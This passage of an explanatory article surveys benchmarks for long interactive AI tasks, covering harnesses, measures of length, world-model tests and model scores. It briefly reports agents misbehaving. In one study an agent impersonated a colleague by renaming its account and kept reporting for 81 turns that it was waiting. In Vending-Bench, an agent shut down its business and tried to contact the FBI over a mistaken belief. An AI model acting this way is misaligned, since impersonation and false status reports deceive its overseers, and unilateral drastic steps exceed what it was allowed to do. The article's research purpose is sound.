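# Benchmarks for long interactive tasks: how they are built, what they measure beyond prediction, and how AI models score on them

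## Prediction tests, interactive tests and long tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks consist of questions in which a model has to describe or explain a text, image or video, or predict what comes next. Others put the model in an environment, such as a computer with files and programs, and give it a goal. The model then has to act, sometimes for hours. It chooses what to look at, and its early mistakes stay in the environment for it to deal with later.

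A school pendulum experiment can test the same physics through passive prediction or through an interactive task. In the prediction test, a person watches a film in which a demonstrator times ten swings of a weight on a string, then stops the weight and shortens the string. The film pauses while the person predicts whether the next ten swings will take more or less time, then resumes and shows whether the prediction was right. In the interactive task, the same person gets a string, some weights and a stopwatch, and has to find out what the time of a swing depends on. The person has to choose which lengths to try, change one thing at a time, notice that a slipped knot has spoiled the last three readings, repeat them, and decide when there are enough readings.

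### Models, agents and environments

A *model* is the trained neural network, which takes in text, often with images, and outputs text. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes models as "stateless" predictors and contrasts them with agents, which keep a state, use tools and work in loops. Stateless means that the network retains nothing between calls unless another program feeds the earlier text back in. A model on its own can answer a question about the film but cannot pick up the string.

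The *harness*, also called a scaffold, is the software that lets a model act. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares harnesses on medical tasks, defines a harness as three procedures. The first builds the text that the model receives at each step from the instructions, the tool descriptions and a selection of the history. The second carries out the action the model has written, such as a command, and collects the result. The third checks whether to stop or repeat the loop. An *agent* is a model m together with a harness h, written (m, h). In the pendulum example, the harness corresponds to the person's hands, a notebook with the earlier readings, and a teacher who says when to stop.

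A score therefore reflects both the model and its harness, and the same model may do worse with a poorer notebook. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also treats evaluating an agent as evaluating the harness and the model together. An *evaluation harness* is different software. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) distinguishes the two by when they run, with the agent's harness working during the task and the evaluation harness afterwards. Anthropic uses "evaluation harness" more broadly, for the software that assigns tasks, records the agent's steps and grades them.

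The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on and observes, such as the string, weights and stopwatch, or a set of files and programs. A *run* is one attempt at one task, from the start to the final state of the environment. Anthropic calls this a "trial". A model's output varies between runs, so evaluators usually run each task several times.

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed by the research organisation Epoch AI and the evaluation group METR, has all of these parts. The agent has to write a working copy of an existing program without seeing its source code. Its environment is a computer with no internet access that holds the original program, its documentation and some example tests. The agent can run the program on any input and see the output. Epoch AI describes the harness as a simple loop with a command line, a text editor and a tool for trying the code on the example tests. After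 the agent finishes, a separate computer checks whether the copy's output exactly matches the original's, partly on tests the agent never saw. Choosing inputs for an unfamiliar program is much like choosing lengths for the string, because how much the agent learns depends on which ones it tries.

### Predicting and acting, formally

The difference between the two halves of the pendulum example has a standard mathematical form, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines with a few terms. An observation, o, is what the agent sees at one moment, such as a stopwatch reading. An action, a, is something the agent does, such as shortening the string. The history is the ordered list of observations and actions so far: o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁ and so on up to the latest observation. The observations depend on the state of the environment, which the agent may not see in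 full. The slipped knot, for example, is part of the state, but the experimenter sees only an odd reading.

The simplest kind of prediction is

p(o_next | history)

Here p is probability, o_next is the next observation, and the vertical bar means "given". The expression assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given the history so far. Zhu treats a history that contains only observations as the passive case. The usual example is video prediction, where the history is the earlier frames.

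A second kind of prediction also takes the next action into account:

p(o_next | history, action)

This is the probability of each possible observation if the agent does a particular thing now. The two can come apart. Suppose the film cuts away while the demonstrator adjusts the string, and suppose that in eight films out of ten the demonstrator shortens it and in the other two lengthens it. A shorter string always swings faster. The best forecast without the action is then

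p(faster | history) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

A viewer could arrive at 0.8 by counting films, without knowing that length matters. When the question specifies the action, the right answers are 1 and 0, and only a viewer who has connected length with speed can give them. Zhu notes that predictors not conditioned on actions average over whatever actions occurred in their data, which limits their use for planning.

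Acting needs a rule of another type, which researchers call a *policy*:

π(action | history)

The Greek letter π (pi) is only a name for the rule. The rule gives a probability for each possible action, whereas the two earlier expressions gave probabilities for observations. Zhu also puts the goal after the bar, because the right action depends on the goal as well as the history. For example, someone who wants a pendulum that ticks once a second will act differently from someone who wants to know whether the weight matters.

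A tester can mark predictions one at a time against what happened, but a policy is scored on its total over the whole run. Zhu defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected total. In an interactive task, the environment returns an observation after each action, and the policy chooses its next action based on the history of actions and observations. A wrong action can therefore change every observation that follows. A wrong answer in a prediction test doesn't change the next question, because the tester supplies the history.

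An agent with perfect knowledge of the second expression could in principle act well by predicting where each course of action leads, taking the first step of the best one, observing the result and planning again. In practice, the number of possible courses grows very fast with the number of steps. Ten possible actions at each of twenty steps give a hundred billion billion courses. Prediction errors also accumulate over the steps. An agent can also learn a policy directly, without an explicit predictor. The formulas therefore don't show how closely skill at predicting is related to skill at acting, so this has to be measured.

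### Acting, length and physical content

Interactive tests often also differ from prediction tests in length and physical content, which are easy to confuse. Researchers have no agreed threshold for a long task, but an hour of a skilled person's work is a convenient rough one. A long task also has many steps that depend on one another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A task has physical content if it concerns objects, forces or materials, whether real or simulated, so a simulated robot arm qualifies. A test can have or lack each of the three properties (interaction, length and physical content), which gives eight possible combinations.

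| Does the agent act on what the test is about? | Physical content? | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | A grid puzzle with a few worked examples | Forecasting a court ruling from the full case file |
| No | Yes | Predicting the next frames of a video | Predicting laboratory results after hours of research |
| Yes | No | Changing a setting in a desktop program | An eight-hour software task |
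| Yes | Yes | Moving a coloured cube with a robot arm | An afternoon's laboratory practical |

A video-prediction test and an eight-hour software task differ in subject, in length and in whether the model has to act. If a model does well on one and badly on the other, the reason may be any of these differences or a mixture of them, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which. It is easier to isolate the reason by changing one property at a time, for example by comparing a two-minute desktop task with a two-hour one.

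In *Science Prediction Universe*, a recent example of a long prediction test, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents full descriptions of real laboratory experiments and asked them to rank the experiments by their measured results. In one task, the agent had to order thirteen copper-catalysed reactions, which differed only in one additive, by how much product each gave. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked on it for 6.6 of the eight hours allowed, searched the web and revised its ranking twice. It scored 0.75, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. The test is interactive if the environment is taken to be the agent's workspace, but not if it is taken to be the experiment, because the agent could not affect the reactions or see the measured yields, which were kept in a separate container. Tu and colleagues contrast their benchmark with tests such as *SciPredict* (2026),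 which mostly require the same sort of prediction in a single answer without tools.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* that no single number of steps separates long tasks from short ones. In their example, a robot agent may move one cube reliably but fail completely when the task takes three moves in a row. Web agents can handle similar numbers of steps.

### Three ways to measure length

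"Length" commonly means the working time a skilled person needs, the time on the clock while the agent runs, or the number of steps the agent takes. These can differ widely for the same task, as they do in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs on a desktop computer. The typical task in its first version takes a person about two minutes, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), and agents average roughly 30 steps. Yet Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang found in *OSWorld-Human* (2025) that agents could need tens of minutes for jobs that people finish in a few. Most of the delay came from calls to the model for planning and checking its own work. Newer agents are still slow at this kind of work. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests the use of single interface components, the fastest set-up took 3.7 times as long as a person and the slowest 21.5 times.

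In programming, by contrast, agents are often faster than people. In one MirrorCode task, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At forty hours a week, that makes the agent roughly six to fifty times faster, though nobody timed a person doing the task. METR likewise reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks the agents complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and look fewer things up.

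Clock time also depends on settings unrelated to the task. Tu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at medium and at maximum reasoning effort. Maximum effort multiplied clock time by a median factor of 4.8 and did not raise the score.

Step counts have a similar weakness. On the much longer tasks of *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 190 steps when it could take one action per step. When the harness let it send several actions together on the same tasks, the average fell to 103 steps, although the number of individual actions rose to about 480.

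A high step count can also be a sign of failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the agent. The study therefore separates the length a task requires from the length of an actual run. Wang, Bai and colleagues define the required length as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need. By their count, finding and buying a pair of headphones on a website takes eight actions, however many an actual agent uses.

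Measuring a task's length in human working time has the advantage that the length stays the same whichever agent takes the test. METR uses this measure to define a model's "time horizon" as the length of task at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

### Why researchers want long interactive tests

Single questions were the main way of testing earlier language models, and they are still the cheapest. Scores on questions and short tasks rose faster than the evidence that models could finish extended work. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the original short desktop tasks, but completed only 20.6% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, which take a person a median of 1.6 hours. The first score alone would have made desktop work look largely solved. Length is only part of the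 reason for the gap, because the newer tasks also include messages that arrive halfway through and information that the agent has to ask for. Risk assessments rely on evidence about extended work, because an agent that can work for days and recover from its own mistakes may be able to break into a network without the skilled person that a question-answering model would need. METR tends to prioritize evaluations that inform assessments of risks from autonomy, and its paper introducing the time horizon, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), discusses what greater autonomy would mean for dangerous capabilities. Tests of agents also need their own methods. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluation bodies, excluded them from its general guidance on running evaluations because they raise extra problems, including the reliability of the agent, the design of its harness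 and the set-up of the sealed-off computer it works in.

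## Deciding which abilities beyond prediction to measure

Interactive tests are slower and more expensive to run than prediction tests, so they are worth using only for abilities that prediction tests would miss. The latest of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, which are run by the ARC Prize foundation, consists of interactive games. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that these games test: exploration, modelling (turning observations into a general rule), goal-setting, and planning and execution. Dividing these abilities slightly differently, into five, makes it easier to write a test item for each.

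### Five abilities and a test item for each

Imagine a small computer game in which the player moves around a grid that contains a crate, a door and three levers.

*Choosing informative experiments.* One of the three levers opens the door, and the player has to find out which in as few pulls as possible. Pulling all three at once opens the door but teaches the player almost nothing. Pulling them one at a time, and restarting the level in between, gives the answer in two pulls at most. Someone watching a recording of the game doesn't need this ability, because whoever made the recording has already chosen which levers to pull.

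One ability to measure is finding the goal when none is stated. For example, a game starts without instructions, and a level ends when the crate is on a blue tile. The player has to notice what happened just before the first level ended, guess that it was the cause, and do it again on purpose in the next level. A prediction test can't measure this because the question specifies what the model should produce.

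*Tracking state that one has changed.* The left lever also moves a wall in another room, out of sight, and twenty moves later the player needs a route through that room. Prediction tests can include memory questions, but here the player also has to decide what to write down. Retaining earlier information can affect scores a lot. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC Prize's games, but its scores tripled once the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. With these settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first.

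A benchmark can measure how quickly a player revises a wrong hypothesis. For example, halfway through a game, the lever that opened the door stops working and a different lever starts to open it. The tester counts how many moves pass before the player's behaviour changes. Revising a hypothesis is harder in one respect for a player than for someone watching a film, who sees contrary evidence regardless of what they believe, because a player who is sure that a lever is useless won't pull it again and so may never see that it now works.

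Another ability to measure is using a prediction to choose an action. Suppose a player knows all the rules of a game and has to push a crate to a blue tile. Crates can't be pulled, so a crate in a corner stays there. When pushing left would put the crate in a corner, the tester can ask "What happens if you push left now?" and separately watch whether the player pushes left. A player who answers correctly and then pushes left anyway has failed to use the prediction.

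### What a chosen observation is worth

A worked example shows how large the advantage of choosing one's own observations can be. A panel has ten switches and a lamp, and there are four candidate rules for when the lamp lights:

- Rule A: switch 1 is on.
- Rule B: switch 2 is on.
- Rule C: an odd number of switches are on.
- Rule D: switch 1 is on and so is at least one other switch.

Suppose that rule A is true. A passive learner sees the panel at random settings, with each switch equally likely to be on or off. Rules A and B disagree at half of all settings, and so do A and C, so a handful of observations will usually eliminate B and C. Rules A and D disagree at only one of the 1,024 possible settings, the one where switch 1 is on and the other nine are off. The chance that 100 random observations all miss it is

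(1023/1024)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91

The passive learner needs about 710 observations to have an even chance of seeing switch 1 on alone. An active learner who has narrowed the candidates to A and D can turn on switch 1 alone and see from the lamp which one is correct.

The standard measure of an experiment's worth is its *expected information gain*:

gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the experiment

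The usual unit is the bit, the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. If A and D are equally likely, turning on switch 1 alone gains one bit, and a random observation gains 1/1024 of a bit on average. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a program that chooses scientific experiments in this way. It keeps a list of candidate models, estimates how much their predictions differ for each possible experiment, and runs the experiment where they differ most. No experiment can identify a model that isn't on the list, so when even the best candidate predicts badly, the program has a language model propose new candidates.

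A passive learner can do better than this if a teacher knows it is stuck between A and D and shows it the setting that distinguishes them. It can also do worse if it only sees what someone does out of habit. If that person never leaves switch 1 on by itself, the learner can't tell the two rules apart, however much film it watches.

### WorldTest and AutumnBench

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, designed a test for how well people and AI models learn from experiments they choose themselves. What they want to measure is the learner's *world model*, meaning its internal or explicit model of how an environment behaves, which it can use to predict the effects of its actions. Their procedure, WorldTest, has two phases, exploration and testing, and goes as follows:

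1. The tester tells the agent what type of question to expect, such as spotting a change in the rules, but gives no details.
2. The agent explores the environment with no goal and no reward. It may reset the environment to its starting state as often as it likes, and it decides when to stop.
3. The tester creates an altered version of the environment and sets an explicit objective in it.
4. The agent acts in the altered version, and its score depends only on what it does there.

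Warrier and colleagues write the third step as a function, τ (tau):

τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H)

M is the environment that the agent explored, and ξ (xi) is the details of the question, which the tester draws at random. The results are an altered environment M′, a scoring rule R and a number of steps H. Because the agent doesn't know ξ while exploring, it can't prepare for one particular question. The agent gets no reward while exploring for a similar reason, since an agent that collected points could memorise a winning routine without learning why it wins. The test scores behaviour, so nobody has to judge a written explanation, and people and very different kinds of AI system can take the same test.

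AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 environments. All are two-dimensional grids, most of them 16 by 16 cells, and they include arcade-style games, simulations of growing plants and sandcastles, and the strategy game Nim. Chance plays a part in 17 of them. The player can press an arrow key, click on a cell or wait. Each environment comes with three tasks, which makes 129 in total:

- In *masked-frame prediction*, the agent watches a sequence with parts covered up and picks which of six options completes the last frame.
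- In *change detection*, one rule changes while the agent is playing, and the agent has to report the moment when it changed. A late report earns partial credit, and a report before the change earns nothing.
- In *planning*, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a target arrangement, this time without being able to reset.

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and collected 20 human attempts at each problem. They gave five models one attempt per problem: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. The human score was higher than every model's in all 43 environments and in all three types of task. Warrier and colleagues describe the human score as near the maximum, while the models often failed. Across the five models, scores rose steadily with computing cost per problem in only 25 of the 43 environments.

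The size of this gap depends partly on how the comparison was made. The human score is a composite that takes the 80th-percentile score on each problem, because many online participants make little effort. It is therefore higher than a typical participant's score. People also saw a moving picture, whereas the models read the grid as lists of colour names.

The records of the exploration phase are more informative than the scores because they show how the models' behavior differed from people's. Resets and waiting each made up about 12.5% of people's distinct actions. Together they made up less than 7% for every model and 2.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet, which never reset in 31 of the 43 environments. Both actions are useful experiments. Waiting shows what the environment does by itself, such as whether a plant grows without water, and a reset lets the player repeat a sequence with one thing changed.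 People seemed to use resets this way, since their actions before and after a reset overlapped by 0.637 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.188 to 0.360 for the models. The models' written reasoning suggested that they treated only clicks and key presses as informative.

The models also had trouble revising the rules they had learned. Especially in masked-frame prediction, they sometimes identified observations that contradicted those rules but still answered according to them. Warrier and colleagues note that the link between resets and scores is only a correlation. Testing whether more resets would have helped would require making the models reset more and measuring the effect.

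### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It also consists of unfamiliar grid games, but the agent has to work out the goal as well as the rules. There are 135 games, according to ddxgz, who keeps a notes page on AI research, and each has several levels. At each step, the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and a list of legal actions.

Scores depend on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it. The official score compares the agent with this baseline on each level and combines the results across games. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level with no more actions than the baseline. If the baseline for a level is 40 actions, an agent that presses buttons at random and finishes in 400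 loses most of the credit. Because the baseline leaves out people who gave up, it is somewhat harder to match than a typical player's performance.

AutumnBench lets agents explore without penalty, but in ARC-AGI-3 every experiment uses up an action. The ARC-AGI-3 score therefore measures how efficiently an agent explores. The score alone can't show whether an agent failed because it misunderstood the rules, didn't identify the goal or planned badly.

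The best frontier model scored 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3 at the benchmark's launch, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Later in the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and 99.95% for GPT-6 at the start of September. By November, three companies had models above 97%.

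These scores depend heavily on how the harness handles memory. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its "provider adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. The table compares the two. Its figures come from ARC Prize, except those for the three newest models with the standard harness, which *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December.

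| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra tracked the state of a game by writing notes in its own compact notation for positions, rules and unfinished plans, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

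The exploration errors in AutumnBench thus describe models from 2025 and don't show that language models in general explore badly. ARC-AGI-3 is also limited, because its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, whereas chance affects more than a third of the AutumnBench environments. Counting actions also doesn't measure how much thinking a player does. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost almost $19,000, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

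An agent's design, as well as its model, can help it explore well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that scored 75.56 on the public competition leaderboard. The agent tests hypotheses about a game with short batches of actions and saves confirmed and rejected rules in files, so they remain available when the model's working memory fills up. With a record of the ideas it has rejected, an agent is less likely to test them again. Frieder attributes the result to many design choices together, so the files alone don't explain it.

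### Comparing active and passive learners

In both benchmarks every player explores for itself, so neither measures how much a player gains by choosing its own observations. That requires a second learner that gets the same observations without choosing them. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on 31 simulated control tasks, including walking, handling objects with a robot arm and simple arcade games.

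All their learners used DreamerV3, a method that trains a small neural network in two parts. One part is a world model, which learns from recorded experience to predict what each action will lead to. The other is a policy, which practises inside the world model's predictions instead of in the real environment. Chen and colleagues compared three versions:

- The *Active* agent collects its own experience as it learns.
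- The *Passive* agent never acts during training. It learns from the complete record of an Active agent's experience, which it has from the start.
- The *Tandem* agent gets the Active agent's training data in exactly the original order. The only difference between the two is the random numbers with which their networks start.

The Passive and Tandem agents generally did worse than the Active agent, even though they learned from the same experience. In a simple maze, only the Active agent reached the goal. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the other agents couldn't correct their mistakes. If the world model wrongly predicts a reward in a corner of the maze, the policy will learn to go there, because it practises on the predictions. An Active agent visits the corner, finds nothing and corrects its world model, whereas a Passive agent keeps the error until the final test, when it heads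 for the corner and ends up in places its data hardly cover. The maze records fit this explanation. The typical spot on the Active agent's final route appeared 650 times in the training data, against about 55 for the Passive agent's route and 37 for the Tandem agent's.

When Chen and colleagues gave the passive learners a world model equivalent to the Active agent's throughout training, their performance still dropped, by amounts that varied between tasks. Training on records of an agent exploring widely reduced the gap, but expert demonstrations alone were not enough, presumably because experts rarely visit the places where a beginner goes wrong. Passive learners also caught up with the Active agent after new interactions amounting to about 6% of their original data, provided they could collect them where their predictions were poor. On some tasks, passive learners learned faster at first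 because the record already contained successful attempts.

Only part of this applies to language models. A DreamerV3 agent starts with no knowledge and adjusts its network over a million steps. A language model has already been trained on a lot of text about levers, mazes and experiments, and its network usually stays fixed during a run, so it learns only from the text in front of it. It also doesn't train a policy on its own faulty predictions during the run, which is what causes the trouble in DreamerV3. The 6% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how much interaction a language model would need. But it's probably still true for language models that a record made by one learner can lack the observations that would correct another's mistakes. A direct test would be to give one language model the record of another's exploration and then ask both the same questions.

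### Agents with an exact simulator

Another way to separate predicting from acting is to give agents perfect predictions and see whether they act better. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, did this with nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families that take both images and text. The tasks were crossing a grid without falling, navigating a realistic 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. At each step an agent could either act or first try an action in a simulator, which was a copy of the environment in its current state and so predicted correctly.

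Access to the simulation tool rarely helped. Averaged over the four tasks, success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose slightly for two. GPT-5's success rate rose from 47% to 48%, while Llama-4-Maverick's fell from 35% to 27%. Some models rarely used the tool, including GPT-5, which used it in only about a fifth of tasks. But low use doesn't explain all the results, because Llama-4-Maverick used the tool in almost all tasks and its success rate fell the most. When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before acting, average performance fell on every task, although some individual results improved, such as GPT-5's rise from 77% to 89% on the grid-crossing task.

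According to Qian and colleagues, the difficulty for agents lies in deciding what to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it. Agents often simulated and replanned repeatedly without taking an action. They also tended to simulate a single plan to confirm it, when comparing several would have been more informative. Success was lower when agents called the simulator more often, although this may be partly because they made more calls on hard tasks.

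Poor prediction can't have been the only obstacle for these models, since correct predictions were available and didn't help. The study doesn't show whether newer models have the same weakness, because the newest model tested was GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra has since behaved very differently. In one ARC-AGI-3 test where it could run its own code, ARC Prize observed it writing simulators and planning programs for individual games and checking their predictions against what happened.

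### Is acting a separate ability?

Some researchers would draw the opposite conclusion from the simulator study. They would argue that the agents had a good predictor and would have succeeded if they had also had a proper planner that used it to search for the best course of action. If they are right, interactive tests are harder than prediction tests but don't measure any further ability.

Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, provide some support for this view. Most of them work at Quome, the company behind the software they used. They had a language model write the rules of a simulated world as a program, and then checked the program. In 24 trials of 20 steps each, the programs predicted every step correctly. A language model that predicted the same worlds one step at a time did not complete a single trial without an error. If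 each step has a probability ε (epsilon) of going wrong, the chance that t steps in a row are all correct is about

(1 − ε)ᵗ

If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, and the errors are independent, it has an 82% chance of predicting 20 steps without a mistake but only a 13% chance for 200. Poor performance on long tasks may therefore come from a low rate of prediction error repeated over many steps, rather than from a separate weakness. Schwoebel and colleagues found that planning with the correct program worked better than planning with an unreliable predictor.

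The strongest evidence for the view comes from ARC-AGI-3. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against everything it has seen so far, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without Schema and 95.35% with it. When games went badly, Zeng and colleagues replayed them with a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, but this is unlikely to explain much of so large a difference. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, an agent from other developers that can also build and test an executable world model, at 100% on the public games.

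Schwoebel and colleagues started from rules a person had written, but in ARC-AGI-3 nobody supplies the rules, so Schema's agent had to act to get the observations from which it wrote its program. A good predictor plus a planner was enough to win the games, but to build the predictor, the agent had to choose experiments and abandon wrong hypotheses.

In theory, even choosing experiments can be reduced to prediction and planning. Suppose a player wins a prize for operating the lamp panel correctly. A perfect planner would take into account what it could learn from each action. It would turn on switch 1 alone because the result could change what it does later, so it wouldn't need a separate instinct to explore. Again, there are too many possible courses of action to consider, and they now also branch with every possible result of an experiment. Real agents take shortcuts, and an agent may have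 good shortcuts for planning but poor ones for choosing experiments. It therefore matters more to a benchmark designer whether the parts can fail separately in actual agents, as they did in the simulator study, than whether acting is a separate ability in principle.

A benchmark can detect such failures by giving agents different amounts of help with the same environment. An agent given the full rules only has to plan. An agent given a record of well-chosen experiments also has to infer the rules, and an agent given neither has to choose the experiments as well. Murphy uses part of this scheme on simulated chemical reactions and other systems. A language model predicts new results either from experiments it chose itself or from experiments chosen by Murphy's program. Because the same model makes the predictions in both cases, a difference in accuracy is probably due to the choice of experiments.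 Designers can test goal-finding in the same way, by telling some agents the goal and withholding it from others.

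## Writing the tasks and building the environment

To turn an idea such as the crate-and-levers game into a benchmark task, builders have to write the instructions, program the environment and decide how a run starts and ends. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for this work called *task validity*, which means that an agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the target ability. A task falls short of this standard if a shortcut lets an agent succeed without the ability, or if a broken tool or missing file makes every agent fail. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws of this kind in seven.

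### Where tasks come from

The most direct source of tasks is work that people already do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. For *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 20 AI researchers, practitioners and software developers collected tasks from everyday use of AI. The benchmark has 138 tasks in 32 scenarios: 50 in game development, 29 in general coding, 19 in research, 15 each in front-end and back-end web development, and 10 in using outside tools through a standard interface. For each task, the experts wrote a request, a list of the files to hand in and grading criteria. Four other experts reviewed all of this material, and a task went into the benchmark only if all four approved it.

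Real projects often contain traces of the answers to the tasks built from them. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results in science. A pilot study using the projects' original code found shortcuts. In the final version, each task runs in an isolated environment built from a human-checked reproduction of the published result, and the agent can't access the test data.

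An invented world gives the builder full control and makes outside knowledge useless, but success in it may not carry over to real work. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains three such worlds, each with rules that the agent has to discover.

A simulated business lies between the two. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), the agent runs a vending machine. General knowledge about shops helps, but the builders control the customers and suppliers. Their company, Andon Labs, has replaced it with *Vending-Bench 2*, which adds problems the company encountered when AI agents ran real vending machines.

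AI models can also write tasks. For *SentinelBench*, Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write 100 tasks in which another agent monitors a website and responds when something happens. The coding agent produced the instructions, a timetable of events and a database query that tests whether the monitoring agent has succeeded. This is much cheaper than hiring experts, but every task then needs checking.

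### Making later steps depend on earlier ones

In AgencyBench, a scenario consists of one to five tasks in order of difficulty, and the results of each affect the next. In one scenario, the agent writes a version of the board game Gomoku and then adds features in four further tasks. A bad design in the first task can cause problems in all the others. This dependence is realistic, but it means that the 138 tasks are not independent measurements. The number of scenarios, 32, is a better guide to how much a score might vary.

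In a simulated shop, the dependence comes from stock and money. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that a seller's decisions affect both long afterward. An agent that spends its starting money on drinks nobody wants can't buy anything better. Backlund and Petersson kept each job simple so that failures would reveal trouble with staying on course rather than with any one difficult step. In one of their runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed an order had arrived before it had. The agent then couldn't stock the machine, decided to close the business and, when the daily fee continued, tried to contact the FBI. Separate one-day tasks would have missed this, because each day would have started with correct information.

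### Hiding the rules of a world

The builder should hide what the agent has to discover and explain nearly everything else. Agents in UltraHorizon know how to act and what to hand in, but not the rules of their world:

- *Mystery Grid* is a 10-by-10 grid with the letters A to E scattered over it. Stepping on a letter changes the agent's score or energy. For example, A gives two points if the total number of steps is divisible by three and otherwise costs one point.
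- In *Sequence Exploration*, the agent enters two strings of five letters, and five hidden rules transform them one after another. The agent sees the result of each rule.
- In *Alien Genetics Laboratory*, the agent crosses organisms that carry three copies of each gene. It has to work out how they inherit size, colour and shell shape, and which combination of shell genes is lethal.

At the end, the agent describes the rules in words, and a language model compares the description with the real ones.

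A good hidden rule takes more than one observation to work out. Letter D in Mystery Grid gives one point while the agent has at least 10 units of energy. Below 10, it takes away two points and adds 10 units of energy. The agent starts with 20 units and uses one per move, so it needs about 11 moves before it can see the second half of the rule. If it steps on D twice near the start, it sees the same effect both times and may submit the wrong rule. But an agent with no hints would have too many possible rules to consider, so the instructions mention that effects may depend on position, energy, step count or number of visits.

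The agent can restart Mystery Grid up to 20 times. Each restart keeps the rules but shuffles the letters and the starting position, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. It also can't repeat a sequence with one thing changed, as AutumnBench players can.

In 2025, Luo and colleagues tested five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in the grid and the genetics laboratory, and all five did badly on the sequences. People scored higher than the models. Allowing more steps didn't reliably raise scores. GLM-4.5 averaged 7.3 points out of 100 on the grid with 125 steps, but 6.6 with 150.

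To find out whether length or the difficulty of individual rules was responsible, Luo and colleagues tested GLM-4.5 on versions of the grid with one to five letters and unlimited exploration. The first two columns below show their results, and the other two are calculated from their figures. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as a move or a note.

| Letters | Share of rules found | Rules found per run | Tool calls per letter |
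|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4% | 0.34 | 46 |
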